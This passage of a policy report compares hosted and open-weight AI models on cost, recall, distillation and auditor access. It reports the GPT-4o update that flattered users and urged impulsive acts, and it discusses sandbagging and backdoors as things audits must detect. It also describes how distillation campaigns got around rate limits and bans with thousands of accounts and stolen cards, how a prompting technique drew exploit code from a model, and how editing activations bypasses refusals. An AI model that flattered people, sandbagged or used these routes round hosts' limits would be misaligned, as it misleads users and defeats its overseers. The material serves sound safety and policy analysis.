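The rent in this example is realistic for older chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median rent in November 2026 at $1.60 an hour for chips released between 2020 and 2023, and at $5.45 for newer ones. Prices move with demand. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40 per cent rise in the rent of the H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip.

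Hosted services can be cheaper. In November 2026, *OpenAI: gpt-oss-120b*, a page on the hosted-model marketplace OpenRouter, listed 20 companies serving that open-weight model for $0.15 to $0.95 per million output tokens. Including the charge for input, a customer who sent as many tokens as they received would pay at most $1.10 per million output tokens. The person in the example pays slightly more than that to do the work themselves.

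The example is slow for gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a single H100 and uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion weights for each token. SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* measured 44,489 tokens a second on one newer chip, though eight in every nine were input, which a chip processes much faster than output. At Sarı's median rent for newer chips, a million output tokens and the accompanying eight million input tokens would cost about $0.31, or about $0.10 at the lower rent SemiAnalysis assumes. The cheapest companies on OpenRouter would charge $0.39 for the same work.

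These low figures assume that the chip is never idle. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured how the cost per token rises when requests are less frequent. On an H100 rented for $6.98 an hour, a model with 8 billion weights cost $0.31 per million output tokens at 100 requests a second and $7.60 at one. A larger model on two H100s cost $15.25 at one request a second, slightly more than the $15 that Anthropic charged for output from its much more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. A person who rents a machine around the clock therefore pays far more per answer than a host's customer if they send it only occasional questions, but may pay less if they keep it busy.

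Buying the chips replaces most of the rent with a large upfront payment. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) calculates the total cost as the purchase price plus electricity for each month of use. *Beyond Release* put the price of the eight chips recommended for running DeepSeek v3 at $256,000 in early 2025. That would pay for 16,000 hours of the rental in the example, or about 22 months of continuous use.

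Small models are far cheaper to run. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), which tested models with roughly 8 to 27 billion weights, reports that one set-up of consumer graphics cards can produce 380 million tokens a day for under $800 a year in electricity. That is less than a cent per million tokens, not counting the price of the cards.

Someone who self-hosts a model still has to pay to run it, so *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of how companies adopt AI, treats self-hosting as a recurring cost, like buying tokens from a host. But no host can refuse them or limit how much they use the model. Customers of hosted open-weight models also have much of this freedom, because someone who reaches one company's limit can go to the other 19.

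### Many small harms or one large one

Some harms grow with the volume of use, because each additional fraudulent message may deceive another victim and each additional program an attacker scans may contain another flaw. Other harms require only one success, such as producing a workable design for a weapon.

Suppose one attempt in a thousand succeeds. A fraudster can expect one victim from 1,000 attempts and 100 from 100,000. Someone who needs only one success has a 63 per cent chance of getting it within 1,000 attempts and is almost certain to get it within 10,000, so further attempts add almost nothing.

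Generating more designs is of limited use to a person designing a weapon, because they still have to find out which design works. If each design has a one in a thousand chance of working and they can build and test only five, their chance of success is about half a per cent, whether the model wrote five designs or five million. A better model would help them by making each design more likely to work, and a model modified to remove its refusals would help by writing designs that the original would not.

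Software flaws fall between the two kinds. One flaw may be enough to break into a network, but a computer can often check a suspected flaw in seconds. A person can therefore make thousands of attempts, far more than the 367 per puzzle in OpenAI's estimate for gpt-oss, and keep whatever works.

For harms of quantity, volume multiplies what the other affordances allow. Using the worked example's invented figures, a person who can make 10 attempts would expect 0.2 successes under the strict host and 9.5 with a modified, private copy. With 1,000 attempts, they would expect 20 and 950. The 20 is probably too high, since a host is more likely to notice 1,000 attempts than 10.

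Anthropic measured a fraud of this kind in April 2026. A Chinese studio had built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with invented people whose messages Claude wrote. The apps advertised their users as fully human and charged for messages. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. No single exchange revealed the fraud, because the instructions to the model looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app.

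The studio could have afforded the tokens for this fraud, whether it rented machines or paid a company on OpenRouter. If each message took 100 tokens, the eight rented accelerators in the example could have written all the messages in about 16 hours, for roughly $260. But people on a dating app expect prompt replies, so the machines would have had to stay on for the full two weeks, at a cost of about $5,400, and would have been idle 95 per cent of the time. The companies on OpenRouter would have charged between $35 and $224 for the same output. Rereading each conversation before every reply would add to all these figures, while a smaller model would need fewer chips.

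Human labour probably limited the studio more. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media so that the other profiles looked genuine. A fraudster who can generate unlimited text still needs people to do what the model can't.

Mass scanning doesn't always need many tokens. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's report downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used a conventional scanning program to search them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. Limits on a model's output volume do little to stop an attacker who uses the model to set up software that then runs by itself.

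At the other extreme, a customer of a service that resold access to Claude drafted a grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The draft included the central hypothesis and the design of the experiments. The proposed work aimed to weaken a virus, and Anthropic does not describe it as a weapons project, but it notes that the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen a virus. Refusals and identity checks could stop a request like this, but a limit on volume could not, because an hour's use is far below any cap that ordinary customers would accept.

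### Distillation as a test of hosted limits

The largest known attempts to get around hosted limits came from AI companies. Distillation requires a large number of replies from the original model, so a host that could really limit volume should be able to prevent it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic broke down by developer the 16 million exchanges that it says three Chinese companies collected. By September it had attributed further campaigns to these and other companies.

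| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
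| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

Rate limits did little to restrict extraction because they apply to accounts, and the companies had thousands of them. The February total averages fewer than 700 exchanges for each of some 24,000 accounts. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. A host could set a lower cap, but that would also stop businesses that legitimately send thousands of requests a day. The total a person can extract is the limit per account times the number of accounts, and the host directly controls only the limit.

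Bans were meant to control the number of accounts. In February Anthropic wrote that a new account replaced each one it banned. When it later banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Anthropic says it now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them, because removing them one at a time achieves little.

Price was not much of an obstacle either. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, then at $15 per million tokens the output would have cost about $2.3 million, far less than the hundreds of millions that Bengio and colleagues give for training a leading model. Anthropic also says services reselling access to Claude often paid with fake or stolen cards, or used stolen keys.

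The counts are uncertain. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* cites an earlier Anthropic count of 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba campaign, from more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The later total includes at least 122 million more, so either the campaign grew after 5 June or Anthropic initially missed most of it, and both possibilities are bad signs for hosted limits.

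All these figures come from Anthropic, and no outside body has published a check of the counts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject and a political one, since it cites distillation as a reason for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that China rejects claims that its developers have used distillation unfairly, and that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said the US government had evidence against Moonshot.

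The companies in the table wanted better products, which is different from planning fraud or an attack. But distillation still affects misuse risk because the company ends up with the new model's weights. It can modify that model, run it privately or publish it, none of which it could do with Claude. High-volume use of a hosted model can therefore give a company roughly the other abilities that come with having weights, though for a weaker model than the original.

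Anthropic argues that distilled copies of a model are unlikely to keep its safeguards. It also reports that in its experiments, distillation helped models develop dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the exchanges used for training contained little about either subject. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had a low refusal rate in Reflection AI's biology tests, which is consistent with the claim about safeguards. But developers decide how much refusal training to give their models, so a low refusal rate is not evidence of distillation.

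Refusals worked better than quotas in at least one campaign, though they protected only one model's hacking skills. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to collect replies about hacking from Claude Fable but gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu then got its replies from an older Claude model and a rival company's model, both of which it considered less protected.

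A cap meant to prevent distillation would also have to take effect early. Anthropic found that a distilled model could improve significantly with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that version within 24 hours.

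## Keeping a copy that cannot be withdrawn

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep them for good, so the developer can't recall that copy, patch it, or stop the person from passing it on.

A developer can delete the file from its website, but this only prevents further downloads from that site. It doesn't recall the model, because existing copies still work. The developer can also patch the model by publishing corrected weights, but each person with the old ones decides whether to replace them. A hospital would probably install the correction, but a fraudster who finds the flaw useful won't. Anyone with a copy can also redistribute it, and a copied file works exactly as well as the original. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes people modifying a published model and uploading the result, which others then download, modify and upload again. Each round makes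 it harder to tell who is responsible for the model.

Licences restore little of this control. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company released both models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that gives everyone a lasting right to use, change and redistribute the files. A stricter licence would let a developer sue companies that broke it, but would hardly deter someone already planning a crime.

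### One lasting copy or a public one

A laboratory with a private copy of a model can keep it permanently, but this adds much less risk than publishing the weights, because the developer knows who has the copy and can require the laboratory by contract to delete it on request, install corrections and not share it. If the laboratory breaks the contract or someone steals the file, the copy can still become public, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model.

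The risk of a leak rises with the number of laboratories that hold the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that each laboratory has a 1 per cent chance per year of leaking its copy. The chance of a leak within five years is then about 5 per cent with one laboratory and about 92 per cent with 50. On these numbers, sharing the weights with 50 trusted laboratories mostly delays a public release.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

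OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that the new version was behaving badly. It flattered people, reinforced their negative emotions and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI limited the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a host places before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the faulty model was gone about four days after the rollout finished.

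OpenAI's pre-launch checks had not caught the problem. Automated tests gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for excessive flattery and released the update anyway. Casper and colleagues credit outside evaluators with finding the fault after release, while OpenAI credits its own monitoring and user feedback.

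Three months later OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b. It acknowledged in the model card that it could not add safeguards or revoke access after release, so it ran its worst-case tests in biology and hacking first. Such tests make a mistake less likely, but they can't cover a fault that nobody thought to look for, like the flattery in April. If such a fault turned up in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could publish a warning and a corrected file, but people who had downloaded the old file could ignore both.

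The case is evidence of how fast a host can recall a model, but not of how much crime a recall prevents, because flattery is a malfunction, not misuse. OpenAI's control over the model also caused the problem, since OpenAI replaced the model for ChatGPT users without announcing the change in advance. Someone running a downloaded model would have kept the old version until they chose to change it.

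### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Governments can cut off a hosted model too. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong external safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on both in a letter to Anthropic.

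According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered only foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department's role. The firm calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

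On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July after 19 days offline.

The two sides disagree about whether the shutdown was justified. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic maintained that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them.

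Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2. If it also published those of K2.7, anyone could already download and keep a model with the ability that the order withdrew, at least for the reported technique. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, though the government eventually lifted the order.

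Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Everyone who uses Fable 5 has to accept the filter, but someone running a downloaded model could decline a similar update, whether to commit a crime or because it kept interrupting their work.

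The government could stop worldwide use of the two models by writing to one company. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same letter could have made it take them off its website, but every downloaded copy would still have worked. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models have so far escaped US export restrictions because nobody can practically contain them after publication. The remaining option for a government is to forbid companies to host or use a published model, which US officials were reportedly considering for Chinese models a month later.

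It is unclear how often governments will use this power over hosted models. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export, so the legal basis is unsettled. But governments don't always need a formal order. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI complied with a government request to limit its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at first, though it objected to such oversight as a long-term arrangement.

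The power to withdraw a model can be misused, or used by mistake. Security teams lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, as did any attackers who were using it. Chamberlain Hrdlicka, another law firm, points out that organisations that had built their work around the model lost it overnight and could do nothing about it. A hospital or ministry outside the United States might reasonably prefer a weaker model on its own machines, because a letter from the US government could not cut off its access.

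### Why mistakes last

The main argument against permanent copies is that they make other mistakes permanent too. A developer decides to publish a model based on the tests it has at the time, and if those tests missed something, the developer can't withdraw the copies. Even if the tests were accurate, the model may become more capable later, because its abilities depend on its tools, instructions and any further training as well as on the published weights.

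*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warned that people with the weights could strengthen a model's dangerous abilities or restore ones the developer had removed.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed ways of improving a finished model, including giving it tools, prompting it better, and having it produce several answers and choose the best. The paper expressed each gain as the extra computing power the original training would have needed to achieve the same improvement. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computing power, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost under 1 per cent as much as the original training.

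The same weights can score very differently depending on how the model is run. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-120b answered 5.2 per cent of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, correctly with brief reasoning and no tools, and 19 per cent with long reasoning and tools. The same change raised its competitive programming rating from 1,595 to 2,622. Both settings were available when OpenAI released the model, so the figures don't measure later improvement, but a tester who used only the weaker setting would have greatly underestimated the model.

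Others can improve a published model without its developer's agreement. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained Llama and Qwen models, which Meta and Alibaba had already published, on reasoning generated by its own R1 model, and they became much better at mathematics. The evidence is more mixed for dangerous skills. When OpenAI modified gpt-oss-120b to test the worst case, the model improved in biology but barely in hacking.

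### How the risk changes over time

The reply to this argument is that an old copy adds less risk once people can freely download a better model. Someone planning a fraud will then use the better one, so withdrawing the old one would achieve little. OpenAI used a version of this reasoning when it compared gpt-oss-120b with existing open models.

A calculation with invented figures shows what depends on the reply. Suppose that a model leads to one harmful use a month that would not otherwise have happened. If the model is hosted and the developer stops the misuse after one month, the total is 1. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can stop it, but suppose that better free models halve the added risk every six months. The total over all future time is

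total = monthly rate × months to halve ÷ ln 2 = 1 × 6 ÷ 0.693 ≈ 8.7

where ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2. If later improvements to the old model cancel the decline, the misuse continues at one a month. It reaches 12 after a year and 120 after ten, and the total has no ceiling.

| Added risk | Stops after one month | Stops after one year | Never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every six months | 0.9 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
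| Halves every two years | 1.0 | 10.1 | 34.6 |
| Stays level | 1.0 | 12.0 | No ceiling |

The first column is for a host that notices misuse quickly. If the host took six months to notice, the total in the top row would be 4.3. If it never noticed, the total would be 8.7, the same as for published weights, because the host wouldn't know it had a reason to withdraw the model.

Most of the uncertainty is about how quickly the risk added by an old copy declines, which nobody has measured for harmful uses. Later improvements are less likely to cancel the decline than the argument about lasting mistakes suggests, because a new training method or better tool usually works on newer open models too, and someone with access to both would still choose the newer one. The decline is more likely to stop because no better open model appears, for instance if developers begin to withhold their weights. It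 could also stop for people who can't afford the hardware for newer models and keep using the old one.

But an old copy's added risk falls because another developer has published a model that is at least as useful for the same harm, and nobody can withdraw that one either. In the example, the harmful uses may continue at one a month, but they no longer count as the old model's marginal risk because the same people could have done the same harm with the newer one. Total risk can therefore keep climbing while each release looks acceptable, as Bengio and colleagues warned. A developer can fairly use marginal risk to decide whether to publish one more model, but a government deciding whether to permit such releases in general should look at total risk.

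### Weights that stop working after a year

Imagining weights that expire helps to separate permanence from the other things that access allows. Suppose a developer could publish weights that stopped working after exactly one year, and nobody could extend the limit. During that year, people could freely inspect the model, modify it, and run it unobserved. Then every copy would fail, including modified copies that people had passed on.

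The middle column of the table shows that if the added risk halves every six months, the expiry date reduces the total from 8.7 to 6.5. Permanence then accounts for only a quarter of the risk, and the rest comes from what people can do in the first year. If the added risk stays level, the total is 12 with the expiry date and grows without limit otherwise. Permanence is therefore most dangerous in a model that no later free model overtakes. That could happen with the most capable model of its time if others stopped publishing models like it.

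An expiry date would also do little against a harm that requires only one success, since a year is plenty of time to obtain a weapon design, and the design would still be usable after the model expired. People could spend the year collecting the model's replies and use them to train another model with no expiry date. A host that can act within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, limits these harms much better than a fixed date.

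Nobody can currently publish weights that expire, because weights are only numbers and the calculation gives the same result whatever the date. A developer could put an expiry check in the software that runs the model, but a user with the weights could run them with different software.

### What permanence gives researchers

Scientists need a model to stay the same if they are to repeat an experiment on it. A hosted model can change without its name changing. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT in the year before May 2025, and it admitted that its release notes for the April update lacked detail. Two teams that studied "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT a few months apart may have studied different models without knowing it. A downloaded model changes only when its holder changes it. Its replies can still vary, because the program running it usually picks each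 token partly at random, but a researcher can keep the random choices the same or average over many replies.

Researchers also need old models, for example to test whether a new training method makes models more honest than earlier ones. Kapoor and colleagues complain that developers of closed models regularly retire older models. Medical researchers have a similar reason to keep a copy, since a hospital may spend months checking that a model summarises patient records accurately and would have to start again if the host replaced it.

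None of this requires the public to have the weights. A host could promise to keep an old version running, but that wouldn't protect against a government order like the one in June 2026. Private copies in a few university archives would protect researchers better, but they could leak. Using the invented 1 per cent figure, five archives would have about a 22 per cent chance of at least one leak in five years. If the added risk halved every six months, a copy leaked at the end of those five years would add about a thousandth of the risk it would have added on the day of release.

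## Research access to internals on the developer's servers

Researchers can study a model's internals without having their own copy. A developer can keep the weights on its own machines, run the researchers' experiments there and send back the results, so that no laboratory or archive has a copy to leak. This is one form of structured access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes it as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. It is meant to prevent people from using the system harmfully, whether or not they mean to, and from getting round those limits by modifying or reproducing the system.

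Limits on use mean little without limits on modification and reproduction, because anyone who can retrain or rebuild a model can leave the restrictions out. Shevlane points out that a weights file is both information that can be copied and a tool that can be used. A developer can allow some uses of a tool it lends out and forbid others, but it can't do this with information it hands over, because the same knowledge serves good and bad purposes. His example is DialoGPT, a 2019 chatbot whose replies were often offensive. Its makers at Microsoft published the model but held back the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Some users then couldn't use the model at all, while others could find substitute code online and use it without restriction.

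By this definition, ordinary hosted access is already structured access. Shevlane's main example is OpenAI's early service for GPT-3, which admitted only approved users and limited what they could build. He thought developers could offer researchers more, for example by running programs that researchers upload to analyse the model's internals and returning the findings. The developer could still monitor the researchers, limit their use and cut them off.

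### Which research needs which access

To find out what such a service would have to offer, Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, sorted the ways researchers use models into five categories and checked which kinds of access each of 66 safety papers used. The papers covered alignment (making models behave as people intend), evaluation (measuring abilities and safety), interpretability (explaining how models work inside) and robustness (making models hold up under attack or in unfamiliar conditions).

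| Category | What a researcher can do | Research that relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send prompts automatically, read logits, choose how the program picks tokens | Almost all papers; robustness work made particular use of logits |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further, with a chosen measure of error or with rewards | Almost three quarters of alignment papers; also robustness |
| Inspecting | Read parameters, activations and gradients | Mostly interpretability |
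| Modifying | Change parameters or activations | Mostly interpretability |
| Supplementary information | Learn about the training data and design, compare related models of different sizes | Alignment and evaluation, which often compared related models |

The "modifying" category is broader than modification as an affordance, because it includes changing activations while the model runs. A researcher might set part of a layer to zero to see what it contributes. This leaves the weights unchanged and affects only one run, but some of the attacks that Che and colleagues used to recover unlearned knowledge also changed activations instead of weights. A host that lets users change activations therefore has to treat such changes as a way around the model's refusals.

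None of the 19 alignment papers or 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone. Five of the 15 evaluation papers did, because most evaluation consisted of sending prompts and reading replies. Researchers at companies mostly studied models their employers had built, while academics mostly used open-weight models or APIs.

The sample favours researchers who already had good access. Bucknall and Trager began with papers from five AI organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and added papers that cited them, so 37 of the 66 papers came from private firms. Counting what researchers used also misses the projects they gave up, but the 12 interviews give some evidence about these. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access largely determined which projects they pursued. Eight complained that they knew too little about the models behind APIs. One researcher published an explanation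 of a model's odd behaviour that assumed a certain kind of training, then heard from several credible sources that the model had never had it.

Interviewees agreed that interpretability needs the deepest access, but they disagreed about whether an interface could provide it. One said researchers currently need "full code access to the model in some complicated way", though an API might be enough in future. Another thought researchers already understood some internal structures well enough to map them without seeing the numbers, for example by changing activations at different points and watching how the output changed. A third objected that any such interface would reveal a lot about the model's design, such as the number and size of its components.

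The disagreement is about whether interpretability work is possible through an interface, and how much the interface reveals. Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher can train a probe (a small classifier that detects some property from activations) without seeing the activations, which is a reason for optimism on both questions. But they left inspecting and modifying internals out of the research API they recommended, because internals are sensitive and the methods that use them were immature. Their proposal covered logits, stable versions, fine-tuning, related models of different sizes, and better information about each model.

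### How the National Deep Inference Fabric works

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a working service led by Northeastern University, has since gone further than that proposal, at least for open-weight models. It runs large models for researchers, who use it through a free software package called NNsight. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment as follows.

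1. The researcher writes the experiment in the programming language Python on their own computer. NNsight downloads an outline of the model, which describes its layers without the weights.
2. NNsight records the researcher's instructions instead of carrying them out. The result is an "intervention graph", a list of operations with the points in the model where each one reads or writes a value.
3. The researcher's computer sends the prompt and the graph to NDIF.
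4. NDIF's machines, which already have the model loaded, run the prompt and carry out each operation when the calculation reaches the right point. If several machines share a very large model, each gets the whole graph but holds only a slice of the weights.
5. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

In one example, a researcher gives Meta's Llama 3.1 8B the words "The truth is the" and raises three numbers in one of its middle layers. The model then ends the sentence with "lie" instead of "truth". The researcher sends a few lines of code and receives one set of logits.

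The weights stay on NDIF's machines. Each experiment works on a copy of the parameters and changes only its own run, so many researchers can share one loaded model without interfering with each other. Keeping the weights in one place is convenient, but it isn't a safeguard for the models NDIF hosts, since anyone can download them elsewhere. The service mainly spares researchers from having to supply the hardware, because a model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of accelerator memory just to load. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed interpretability papers since February 2023 and found that 60.6 per cent studied models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

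A closed model would need extra protection. NNsight users can write experiments that update weights or train the model, so the host would have to stop them from marking the weights for saving. The outline in step 1 would also reveal the model's design, which was the third interviewee's worry. Bucknall and Trager mention a possible remedy from OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, in which an auditor writes and tests code on a mock version of the system and the developer then runs it on the real one.

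NDIF can also reveal much less about a model's weights than Petals, an older system for sharing large models, if it sends the researcher only scores. Petals sends activations to the researcher's computer, where the researcher alters them and sends them back. NDIF does this work on the server and can return a single score, which made it much faster than Petals in experiments of this kind.

Northeastern University (2024) announced a $9 million grant for the project from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The service was running by April 2026, although NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, written in 2026, still describes it in the future tense. NDIF's *The Fabric* describes it as free and open to educational and research users with an American affiliation or collaborator, and NDIF's *NNsight* lists models from the Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 families.

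NDIF hosts no closed models, although Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider hosting them technically feasible. Anthropic's staff have used an internal system called Garçon to inspect large models remotely since about 2021, so the main obstacles to letting outsiders do the same are trust and cost. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on a closed model. Their review relied on public information, so it could have missed private arrangements. The deepest access they found included log-probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and versions of safety filters that OpenAI and Anthropic shared with the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart.

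### Why auditors want more than outputs

Stephen Casper and others argued for deeper access in a 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, and Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, build on it. Their basic argument is that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of possible prompts. Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave whenever a particular string of ten tokens appears. This flaw is called a backdoor. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token strings, so an auditor who only sends prompts will almost certainly never find the backdoor.

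Outputs can also mislead an auditor about what a model can do. A refusal may hide an ability, and a model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. An auditor can get around refusals by testing a version without refusal training. Probes on activations may help detect sandbagging, but the evidence for them is weaker. In 2023, one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees was fairly confident that no interpretability method was advanced enough to support confident claims about safety.

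The case for fine-tuning access is stronger because the tampering tests by Che and colleagues support it. Those tests used open-weight models, and most of the evidence for reading internals also comes from such models.

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each including everything in the level below. They match the levels to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which calls for developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining that concretely.

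| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Outputs, written reasoning, a version without refusal training, the option to turn filters off | Log-probabilities, fine-tuning on any data, responses of the filters | Activations, gradients, all logits, fine-tuning with a custom objective, the filters themselves |
| Information | Topics in the training data, the system prompt, how well safeguards perform | Detailed test methods, settings for tools | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports, filter thresholds |
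| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Still larger jumps, or a release decision that depends on the results |
| Standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" methods |

The last row is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation, not an official one. They acknowledge that the Code leaves room for disagreement, and that a developer could follow best practice or the state of the art and still not comply. The Code defines "best practice" as what developers generally accept, so a standard tied to it may stay low if no developer goes beyond current practice. Charnock and colleagues think Level 2 is clearly within reach of the leading companies.

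In practice, outside evaluators get too little time as well as too little access. They had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough to run existing tests but rarely enough to design new ones, so an auditor on that schedule would get little use from activations and gradients.

### What still leaks

A host can make copying the weights through a research interface very slow by capping how much data leaves its servers. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, proposed this for closed models. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, and the host returns at most one gigabyte a day. Then

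days to copy = size of weights ÷ data returned per day = 1,000 GB ÷ 1 GB = 1,000

This limit applies to any method of exact copying, because nobody can learn more about the weights than the server sends. Bau expected a vigilant host to notice an attempt that would take the bandwidth of all its users for many months or years.

The cap has to cover all users together. If it applied to each account, a thousand colluding accounts could copy the model in a day, and the distillation campaigns against Anthropic used many more accounts than that. But a shared cap leaves little data for each honest user. If 500 researchers divide one gigabyte a day, each gets two megabytes. That is enough for half a million tokens of text at about four bytes per token, but only enough for the activations of about 244 tokens at a single layer with 4,096 activations per token. A full set of gradients contains one number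 per weight, so returning it once would take as long as returning the model. Researchers can work under such a cap only if the server does most of the calculation, as NDIF's does.

Much of what a dishonest user might want is far smaller than the weights.

| What the user takes | Data | Time under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights at full precision | 1 TB | 1,000 days |
| All the weights, compressed to a quarter of the size | 250 GB | 250 days |
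| 151 million replies of 1,000 tokens | 604 GB | 604 days |
| 150,000 replies of 1,000 tokens | 0.6 GB | About 14 hours |
| The last layer (4,096 activations, 50,000 tokens) | 0.41 GB | About 10 hours |
| One harmful answer of 5,000 tokens | 20 KB | About 2 seconds |

The two rows of replies use the numbers of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba and, in February 2026, to DeepSeek. A cap of this size would have made Alibaba's campaign take well over a year and barely delayed DeepSeek's. Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer from logits, so a host that returns full logits should expect others to be able to recover it.

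Activations might make copying easier than these figures suggest. Bucknall and Trager write that someone with comprehensive access to activations could approximately infer the weights "without significant difficulty", but they cite no source for this. The attack by Carlini and colleagues, which used only the final scores, recovered only the last layer. A rough copy needs less data than an exact one, so the 1,000-day figure doesn't rule one out. The cap still helps, because activations take up a lot of data.

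The bottom row of the table matters most for misuse risk. A cap on data doesn't stop dangerous answers from leaving the server, and evaluators who test for dangerous abilities deliberately ask for such answers.

### A dishonest evaluator

Charnock and colleagues consider an evaluator who uses a version of a model that doesn't refuse requests to help with a cyberattack. Level 1, the lowest level of access, includes such a version, so it already carries much of the potential for direct misuse. The higher levels add fine-tuning, which could teach the model new skills, and reveal more about the developer's secrets and the weak points of its filters.

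It is uncertain how much the developer's monitoring would help. In the worked example, a harmful project that uses a model without refusals succeeds with probability 0.095 under the strict host and 0.855 under the weak one. Honest evaluators send alarming requests as part of their job, so a filter that flags such requests would flag them along with dishonest evaluators. Unless the developer has another way to distinguish the two, the weak host is the better comparison.

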